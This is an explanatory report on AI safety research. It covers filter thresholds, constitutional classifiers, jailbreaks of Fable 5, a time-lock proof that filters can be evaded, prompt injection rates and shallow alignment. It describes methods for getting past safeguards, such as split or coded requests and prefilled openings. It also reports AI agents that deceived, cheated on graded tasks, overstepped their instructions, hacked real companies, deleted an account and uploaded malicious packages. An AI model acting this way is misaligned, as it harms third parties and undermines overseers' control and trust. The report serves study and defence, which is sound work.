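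Few papers at leading technical AI conferences address harms to thinking and mental health. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from these conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and 10 concerned cognitive or mental health threats. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. These topics were also scarce in the technical documents that seven leading developers published between 2022 and 2025.

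A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and Chalkidis and Søgaard treat their figures as approximate. But the search would have to miss a great many papers to change the overall result. The choice of conferences matters more, because much of the evidence they cite on deskilling and dependence appeared elsewhere, including in a medical journal, and the studies of young people came mostly from CHI. Researchers do study these harms, but they seldom publish that work at the conferences where others present new alignment training methods.

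Strauss and colleagues found that research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities, while Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers' documents had covered discrimination from the start. These findings are compatible, because a company can test each new model for bias without publishing research on the subject. Counting papers is a poor way to measure effort because it leaves out the staff who run filters and investigate accounts, and gives a small experiment the same weight as a project of several years.

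### Proposed reasons for the pattern

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five reasons why some harms receive much more attention than others. They describe the list as "heavily based on our perception" and did not test any of the reasons. Some of the other studies contain indirect evidence about them.

| Proposed reason | How it would direct effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Companies first address what the law covers, such as discrimination and illegal content | Opinion; it does not directly explain the choices of academics, whom these laws do not bind |
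| Commercial interest | Companies fix faults that cost them customers, and have little reason to discourage use | Opinion, with some support: accuracy accounts for about a third of the corporate papers on high-stakes problems that Strauss and colleagues found, but an eighth of the academic ones |
| Ease of measurement | A forbidden picture is easier to identify than a slow change in a person | Opinion; false claims are hard to check too, yet information hazards are the most studied area |
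| Quick results | Researchers need publications and choose problems where progress is likely | Opinion; Saha and colleagues found no long-term studies, but cost could also explain that |
| Industry influence | Academics follow the topics and tools of the companies that lead the field | Partly measured: corporate papers average 78 citations and academic papers 22, according to Strauss and colleagues |

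The citation figures show that other researchers pay attention to corporate work, but not that academics changed their topics because of it. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities co-authored surprisingly few papers. Academics also wrote 53 papers on misinformation, while companies wrote 8. This gap is wider than academics' larger total output would predict, so universities have kept some research interests of their own.

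Strauss and colleagues add that even outside researchers who want to study how people use AI systems often cannot get the data. Companies hold the usage records, so these researchers mostly have to work with incident reports, old or heavily summarised chat data, and tests of public models.

Some of these explanations could be tested. In 2026, China introduced rules for human-like AI services that include limits on usage time and assessments of mental risk. If regulation directs research, Chinese developers should start to publish more about dependence than developers elsewhere. If the main obstacle is that dependence is hard to measure, a good public test for it should increase research even in countries without such rules.

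### Rare but severe risks

People who worry about catastrophic AI risks reject the idea that research should follow counts of recorded harm such as these. Strauss and colleagues, who criticise this position, trace alignment and evaluation research to a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but potentially catastrophic events, and argue that it has drawn attention away from the harms of systems already in use.

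The case for that emphasis rests on defining risk as probability combined with consequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Yet there is a 99% chance that it will not happen in a given decade, and an incident database would then contain no evidence of the risk. If the damage could not be undone, waiting for the first case would be a very bad way to learn about the risk. The safeguards against biological weapons that several companies added in 2025 follow this logic.

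The weak point is the probability. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to one death a year, and past events can't tell us which probability is right. Strauss and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. The comparison is a little unfair to people who use finite numbers and are willing to revise them, but it does show the danger of basing a conclusion only on the size of an imagined disaster.

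The argument supports work on catastrophes, but it doesn't justify neglecting dependence or deskilling. Even if there had been ten times as many papers on cognitive and mental health in 2025, they would have made up only about 0.6% of the papers at those conferences. It is also unclear whether work on catastrophic risks crowded them out. The largest areas in Chalkidis and Søgaard's count were information hazards and discrimination, well ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons, although the count had no category for loss of control over AI.

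## Why do filters still let harmful requests and answers through?

The strongest filters in use guard against rare but severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Some harmful requests still get past them, partly because every filter makes mistakes that a patient attacker can look for, and partly because the fact that makes a request harmful often doesn't appear in the text.

### How a filter decides

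Most filters are classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to score text. A simple classifier turns the text into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples tend to get higher totals than harmless ones. A formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks every text that scores above a threshold the company sets.

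No threshold separates harmful from harmless text perfectly, because their scores overlap. Suppose a student's question about toxic gases scores 0.6 and a carefully disguised request for a chemical weapon scores 0.4. A filter that blocks everything above 0.5 stops the student and lets the disguised request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches that request but blocks more students, while raising it to 0.7 lets the student's question through along with more harmful requests. To reduce both errors at once, the developer has to improve the scores.

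Developers often set a filter's threshold by first deciding how many false alarms they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats, and then counted the attacks that got through. Their filters also score an answer while the model is still writing it. One averages the score over recent word fragments so that a single alarming word does not stop a harmless answer.

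Small error rates produce many errors when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Total | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,000 | about 50,000 | about 9,949,000 |

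Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful, so the company can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.05%, about one flag in six would be correct. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, about two flags in three would be correct even at the original false alarm rate. A filter's accuracy in a test with many harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often its flags will be correct in ordinary use.

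### Retries, bans and shared blind spots

The figure of 50 missed requests is based on each person asking once. Someone with an independent 5% chance of success on each try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95²⁰).

If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance of success per account falls to 14%, and the attacker needs seven accounts to make 20 tries. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open another account. Bans also require reliable flags. In the example above, a company that banned people at their first flag would ban them for more than 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. Waiting for three flags protects most users from a ban over occasional mistakes by the filter, but it doesn't protect a toxicologist whose ordinary work sets off the filter every day.

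Real attempts are not independent either. At one extreme, 5% of attackers could know a method that always works while the other 95% never find one. An attacker who tries 20 times would then be no more likely to succeed than one who tries once. The danger in that case is that the method spreads, since anyone who learns it can use it until the company fixes the filter. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

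A second filter helps less when its mistakes overlap with the first's. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues examined this with about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain information about weapons. Two filters built from separate language models tended to rank the attacks similarly. A probe, a small formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, produced less similar rankings. Combining the probe with one filter stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, and took less computation. The researchers chose the best weighting of probe and filter using the same attacks on which they tested it, which overstates its performance, but an equal weighting did nearly as well.

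### Constitutional classifiers

The probe belongs to a family of filters called constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The company wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what its Claude models may help with. It used these rules to generate artificial training examples, then trained one filter for requests and another for answers. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals.

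In Anthropic's test, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase in refusals that Anthropic described as not statistically significant when it first announced the system. The company also offered rewards for breaking the filters, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

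Further testing revealed two weaknesses caused by judging requests and answers separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through innocent material and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to a filter that couldn't see the original request. These disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a poor answer, but the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

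Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. This needed 50% more compute, so they put a less compute-intensive filter in front of it that checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the probe does this first check and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

Testers attacked each version to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows how many attacks obtained answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

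| Version | Filter cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large. Anthropic estimates that the final version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. The improvement in security is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the rate found for the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would reveal between three and four serious attacks on average, but about 12% of the time they would reveal one or none by chance alone. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed during the study.

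The size of the drop in refusals depends on which version is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, the reduction is about a third, and the final version refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. That is good evidence that finding one is hard, but not that none exists. Nobody in the reward programme found one attack that made the earlier two-stage version answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

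### The price of a wide safety margin

A more capable model makes each missed request more dangerous, so its developer may accept many more false alarms. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations, while the general public got Fable 5, with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity filters to block many requests it considered probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should then get answers only to requests within this margin, which are probably harmless.

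Even with the margin, there was a dispute over whether Fable 5 had been jailbroken. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. But Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that users had got around the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Separately, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

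Anthropic argued that the Amazon method had exposed nothing unique to its new model, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a filter's failure is separate from the harm it causes. If attackers could get the same result elsewhere, the method caused little additional harm even though it got past the filter.

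Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The developers already knew about this method, so the 99% figure can't be used to predict how well the filter will block the next one.

Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks to make such disputes easier to settle. The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Under this scale, people can bypass a filter often without any of the jailbreaks being severe, so the number of bypasses would be a poor measure of harm.

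A company may accept extensive over-blocking, as Anthropic did with biology questions. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A less capable model answered the blocked requests, which made a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal. In August, after rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, the company reduced switches to the weaker model by about 85%. People should now have fewer problems with questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

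In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the new model was more capable, yet reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch. Moving a threshold cannot achieve both, so the filter must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A proof that some filters must fail

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no filter can catch every harmful request if it checks requests before they reach the model, runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's internal workings. They consider the speed limit realistic because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and would raise the same question of trust.

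The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solver has to square r, divide by n, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, t times in all. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. As far as cryptographers know, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers does not help. The setter can use the primes to take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

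For example, take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 4, and immediately calculates 2^4 = 16. With huge primes and a very large t, the solver needs a long time, but the setter still needs very little.

The attack on the filter then has four steps.

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. To anyone without the solution, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits.
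2. Text generators pick each word partly at random. The attacker runs a generator of innocent requests but uses the digits from the first step in place of its random choices. The result reads like any other innocent request.
3. The filter checks the request. To notice anything unusual, it would have to solve the puzzle, and it does not have time. A usable filter must accept almost all innocent requests, so it accepts this one too.
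4. The model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

A fast filter that could tell these requests from innocent ones could also be used to break the puzzle without the slow computation it is meant to require. The theorem therefore holds as long as time-lock puzzles really are slow to solve. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat much more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

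A separate theorem covers filters that read both the request and the finished answer. For any model, Ball and colleagues show how to construct another, about equally fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. This holds even for a filter that runs longer than the model, because the model can hide a puzzle in its answer that would take far longer still to solve. The proof also constructs its own standard of harm, under which the message locked inside an answer determines whether the answer is harmful. Neither the model nor the filter can look up that message. The standard represents what would happen if someone acted on the answer. The researchers suggest a more ordinary example, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

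Both theorems show that such models exist, not that deployed models are like this. The attack on request filters needs a model that extracts hidden digits from a request's wording, whereas an ordinary chatbot would probably just answer the innocent question. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but respond that apparently artificial weaknesses have led to real attacks before, including the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair warning about models from an untrusted developer. For other models, someone would still have to show that normal training can produce the required behaviour.

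The theorem about requests also does not apply to the other safeguards. If the hidden instruction asked for a weapon recipe and the model wrote it out plainly, an answer filter could still block the recipe. To get past that filter too, the model would have to disguise its answer.

Checks inside the model also remain possible. The model has to decrypt a hidden instruction before following it, so some trace of the instruction may appear in its internal calculations. The proof does not cover probes that read those calculations, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues built, so it leaves open whether a probe would recognise the instruction.

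Ball and colleagues' proofs support the claim that a filter outside the model cannot guarantee safety for every possible model. Their conclusion that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement goes further than these proofs. A filter that cannot guarantee safety can still be well worth having, as the drop from 86% to 4.4% shows.

### Split projects and shared answers

Some harmful uses would get past a filter even without cryptography or an unusual model. For example, a person can divide a harmful project into requests that are each harmless. An exchange classifier can connect the pieces if they appear in one conversation, and account monitoring may connect several conversations. But if the person uses accounts at different companies, no company has all the pieces.

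In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks between two models. They gave the difficult but innocent parts to a capable model that refused harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that was less likely to refuse. For tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone. The models in that study are now old, but the method does not depend on a fault in a particular model, so better filtering of single requests would not prevent it.

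Splitting a project into separate questions still requires the person to know which pieces it needs, recognise wrong answers and assemble the parts. In the study, a weak model could do some of the planning, but this is probably harder for a project such as a biological weapon, where much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work. Splitting may therefore help experts more than beginners. Companies could share information about suspicious accounts to detect splitting, but this would expose many innocent users to scrutiny because each piece on its own is an ordinary question.

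The other problem arises even with a single request. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. If they use the same words, the filter gives both requests the same score, and no threshold can block one request and allow the other. More training data would not help, because the difference between the two people is not in the text.

The company then has to decide whether to answer everyone or no one. Let p be the share of people asking who would misuse the answer, H the extra harm each of them would do with it, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Blocking is worthwhile if

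p × H > (1 − p) × C.

If 1 in 100,000 people who ask about a lethal dose is a poisoner, and each refusal wastes $1 worth of a nurse's time, the answer would have to add about $100,000 of harm per poisoner to justify blocking it. A murder does far more harm than that, but the dose is in reference books, so the chatbot's answer adds little. Instructions that would help someone start an epidemic and are hard to find elsewhere could add enough harm to justify blocking thousands of legitimate researchers. The calculation depends on the share of askers who mean harm, which a company has little chance of measuring when they send the same text as everyone else.

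Many questions in medicine and security can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into prohibited uses, high-risk and low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. Breaking into a computer system falls under high-risk dual use, because professionals do it to test their clients' security. The company says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and with what authorisation.

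### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without considering where and how people use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email's text may be identical to a legitimate business message, and the harmful part may be in the link, which the model never receives. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse a lot of normal office work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to be outside the model, in places such as email scanners.

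One objection is that some outputs have few legitimate uses in any setting. Anthropic prohibits uses such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, on the grounds that they help attackers far more than defenders. Sexual images of children are another example. Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions could cover such cases, so the disagreement is partly about how many there are. Model-level refusals seem well worth their drawbacks for weapons and malicious software, but probably not for persuasive emails.

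Another objection is that outside defences may be weak or absent. An email provider can scan a message for a bad link, but no comparable check protects people from a dangerous pathogen. The model's developer can also block a request before any harm occurs, and at one point instead of at thousands. These are strong reasons to filter the most severe misuse, even if filters catch only part of it and block some good research.

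A company can also collect the missing context. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes that let cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations apply for the version with looser safeguards. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the nurse and the poisoner, because it lets the company treat identical requests differently. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since the two versions are the same model and differ only in their safeguards and who may use them. However, someone has to check the applicants, some legitimate users will not qualify, and an approved organisation may still have a dishonest or careless employee.

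### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction comes from material that an AI agent reads while working for an honest user. Knowing who the user is therefore does not help, and banning the account does little because it belongs to the victim.

These attacks work because a language model receives its user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers can mark the source of each part and train the model to respect the difference, but this does not guarantee that it will. A filter cannot remove all instructions from the material, because the user may need the commands in a software manual or want the agent to do a task described in a colleague's email.

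Attacks succeed far more often in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without them and 57.1% with them.

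Real attacks can differ greatly from independent tries. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a success rate of about 79% after eight attempts. They needed 200, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit while others resisted almost every attempt. The safeguards helped, but they still failed in more than half the cases against a persistent attacker.

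Later models have done much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview in 19 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, compared with about 18% against Opus 4.6. The success rate against Mythos Preview stayed close to zero after 100 attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In coding tests with attackers who adapted their methods, the success rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Mythos 5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy citing Anthropic's safety document.

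The coding result does not show a decline from Opus 4.6's 0%, because the tests differed. Nor do any of these numbers give the chance that an agent will be hijacked during a normal working day, because that depends partly on how often it encounters planted instructions, which the tests do not measure.

Even a very low attack success rate can matter if many agents read the same page. If 100,000 agents read one planted instruction and each had an independent 0.1% chance of following it, about 100 would follow it. But many of them may run the same model, in which case an instruction that works on one is likely to work on others, and the real number could be close to zero or far above 100.

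The damage also depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can read a user's email but cannot send or delete anything has fewer ways to leak or destroy it, even if it follows a planted instruction. Requiring the user's approval for payments or deletions also limits the damage, if the user reads each request before approving it. Both measures make the agent less convenient, but limiting permissions, unlike filtering, does not require recognising the attack.

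## Why does alignment training suppress harmful behaviour without removing it?

Unlike filters and limits on permissions, alignment training changes the model itself, so that it produces fewer harmful answers. The usual method makes these answers very rare for ordinary prompts but less rare for some unusual ones, and it doesn't reduce their probability to zero for any prompt.

### How training on preferences works

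Before alignment training, a model has learned to continue all kinds of text, including scams and instructions for crimes. To change this, the developer has the model write several answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these comparisons to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The main model then writes more answers, and training makes those with high predicted ratings, called rewards, more likely.

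The reward model makes mistakes, so unrestrained training would favour answers that score well only because of those mistakes. Developers therefore penalise changes to the model's original probabilities, and a number called β sets how heavy the penalty is. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, then for each prompt

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

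Here exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula uses ∝ because the new probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a prompt were harmful before training, and harmful answers earn a reward 10β lower than harmless ones. The ratio of harmful to harmless answers starts at 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Training multiplies it by exp(−10), which leaves about 11 harmful answers in a million. The table shows the results for smaller reward gaps.

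| Reward gap | Training multiplies the ratio by | Harmful answers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10β | 0.000045 | 11 in a million |
| 6β | 0.0025 | 620 in a million |
| 2β | 0.135 | 3.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |

An unusual prompt that shrinks the gap from 10β to 2β makes harmful answers almost 3,000 times as common. The gap can shrink because the people who compare answers for training mostly see ordinary requests. If someone asks in a rare language or hides the request in a long story, the training data contains few similar examples, and the model may treat the harmful answer as only slightly worse than a refusal.

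When alignment training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward / β), any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards, because exp(reward / β) is greater than zero for any finite reward. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proves that the same holds for every method that only multiplies the old probabilities by positive numbers. To reduce the probability of every harmful answer to zero, the developer would have to give each one an infinitely low reward, which would require a flawless way of recognising harmful answers.

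The proof does not establish how large the remaining probability is, and it would hold even if that probability were one in a trillion. Real training also only approximates the formula. Many systems discard the least likely words as they generate text, which can make some very rare answers impossible in practice.

A theoretical result from 2023 suggests that attackers can make rare behaviour common. Wolf and colleagues treated a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They proved that if the bad part keeps any probability, a long enough prompt can make its behaviour dominate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the bad part start at 1 to 100,000 and that each sentence of the prompt is three times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. Each sentence then triples the odds, and after 11 sentences the bad part is more likely than the good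 one. The proof does not show that such sentences are easy to find. A model can also learn to refuse suspicious prompts, in which case a longer prompt would not help.

### Why safety training mostly affects the first words

A language model writes one word fragment at a time, basing each on all the text before it. Even a model without safety training will usually continue "I'm sorry, but" with a refusal, so safety training can produce a refusal by changing little more than how a response begins.

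In 2024, Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2 and Gemma models with versions that had no safety training. They found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. Several known attacks exploited this. For example, if an attacker supplied an agreeable opening, the model tended to continue from it, because training had changed little of what came next. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI in peer review, summarises their paper.

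*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why safety training mainly changes the first words of an answer, even when the training examples contain complete refusals. Training corrects a model most where it gave the right next fragment of text a low probability. If a model gave "I'm sorry" a 1% chance, it needs a large correction there, but it may already give the rest of the refusal a 98% chance once those words are in place, so little correction follows. The paper also reports that harmful text inserted at a random point in an answer, not just at the opening, can make the model continue in the same way.

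Qi and colleagues proposed training on answers that begin badly and then turn back to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead tested training in stages, which also extended the effect further into the answer. Across the 20th to 100th fragments of unsafe answers, the average reduction in likelihood rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in this field, the typical fragment went from about 27 times less likely to about 8,100 times less likely. The models also became better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of an answer. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on particular unsafe texts, and the same harmful content in other words might be less suppressed.

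Another repair has the model assess the request, commit to a decision, and then write its reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that, with this method, the effect of training spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. The paper concludes that this removes the single weak point at the start of an answer. But overwriting the decision made the replies safer or less safe accordingly, so the decision remains an attractive target for anyone who can tamper with it.

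Even when safety training is shallow, the model still has information about harm later in an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, although the model kept writing. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn, the model often stopped and refused. They could also detect the signs at that marker with a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues built. A company could run such a check at any point in an answer, but someone with a private copy of the model could skip it or remove the safety training altogether.

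### Is there a floor under the remaining harm?

Dutt and colleagues tested whether filters could remove the harmful answers that models still give after safety training. They gave safety-trained open-weight models cybersecurity requests with an innocent framing and harmful requests from a public safety dataset.

Each of their filters collects up to a set number of answers to the same prompt and chooses one to show, rather than blocking answers. The simplest picks the answer with the lowest score for suspicious keywords. Another also uses the answer's length and signs of confidence. A third uses some of the answers to calculate a typical risk score, then accepts one that scores below a threshold. A separate program labelled the chosen answer as harmful or harmless, also based on words and phrases, such as hacking terms, step-by-step instructions and refusals.

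The table gives the share of answers labelled harmful with the simplest filter, which did best. The figures in brackets are billions of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size.

| Model | 1 answer drawn | Up to 16 | Up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The other two filters ended between one and four percentage points higher. A fourth, which combined several kinds of check, did not reach zero either. Dutt and colleagues call this result a plateau and the remaining harm a "harm floor". They also tested a small set of prompts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model gave some answers that the program labelled harmful, but the set was too small to estimate how often this happens.

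The evidence for a plateau is weak. Between 16 and 64 answers, the rate still fell by two or three points for all nine combinations of model and filter. For the largest model with the simplest filter, this drop was a quarter of the remaining harm. But the drops are about the size of the noise. With only one answer to choose from, the filters should perform alike, yet their results for the same model differ by up to three points.

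Labelling errors may also account for some of the floor. Suppose the program recognises every harmful answer but wrongly labels 8% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the measured rate would be about 9%, the same as the lowest figure in the table. Such mistakes are likely because many useful answers about computer security contain words such as "exploit". The program could also miss harmful advice written in plain language, and then the true rate would be higher. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use human evaluation. Having people check a few hundred of the remaining answers would largely settle the question.

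The theory does not predict a fixed minimum of remaining harm either. One of their theorems gives a lower limit on that harm proportional to d/m, where d measures how complicated the set of harmful answers is and m is the number of times the filter may query the model, so the limit shrinks towards zero as m grows. Another theorem, like Ball and colleagues' proofs about filters, relies on harm that cryptography hides from the filter. The argument also assumes that a filter always shows one of the model's answers. A real filter can withhold all of them, although this leads to over-blocking.

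Even if the floor is real, it matters only if it is high enough to do damage. With 1,000 harmful requests a day, a 9% floor would let 90 succeed daily, while a floor of 11 in a million would let one succeed about every three months. The second rate would be negligible for scam emails, which criminals can write without AI, but it might not be for a weapon that could kill a million people.

### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

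The formula gives more weight to whatever earns a high reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. If answers that flatter people get higher ratings, training makes flattery more likely. AI agents also learn from practice tasks that software grades automatically, and they can pass some of these by cheating. If cheating earned a reward 3β higher than an honest attempt, the ideal result would multiply the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by about 20.

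Two companies reported serious problems with the behaviour of their agents in 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. A model that works alone for longer has more opportunities to overstep, so the same tendency becomes more dangerous.

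In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, OpenAI had found the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. GPT-6.1's failure suggests that good behaviour does not carry over automatically from one model to the next. GPT-6.1 was not necessarily worse than GPT-6, because OpenAI may have raised its standard in between. Training fell short, but testing caught the problem before the public could use the model.

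Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company discovered the problem only after the models had done damage. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, but found no others as severe.

The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without Anthropic's cybersecurity filters.

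- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. It downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real.
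- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried repeatedly to abandon the task. The test software did not let it stop, and it went on to break into an outside system.

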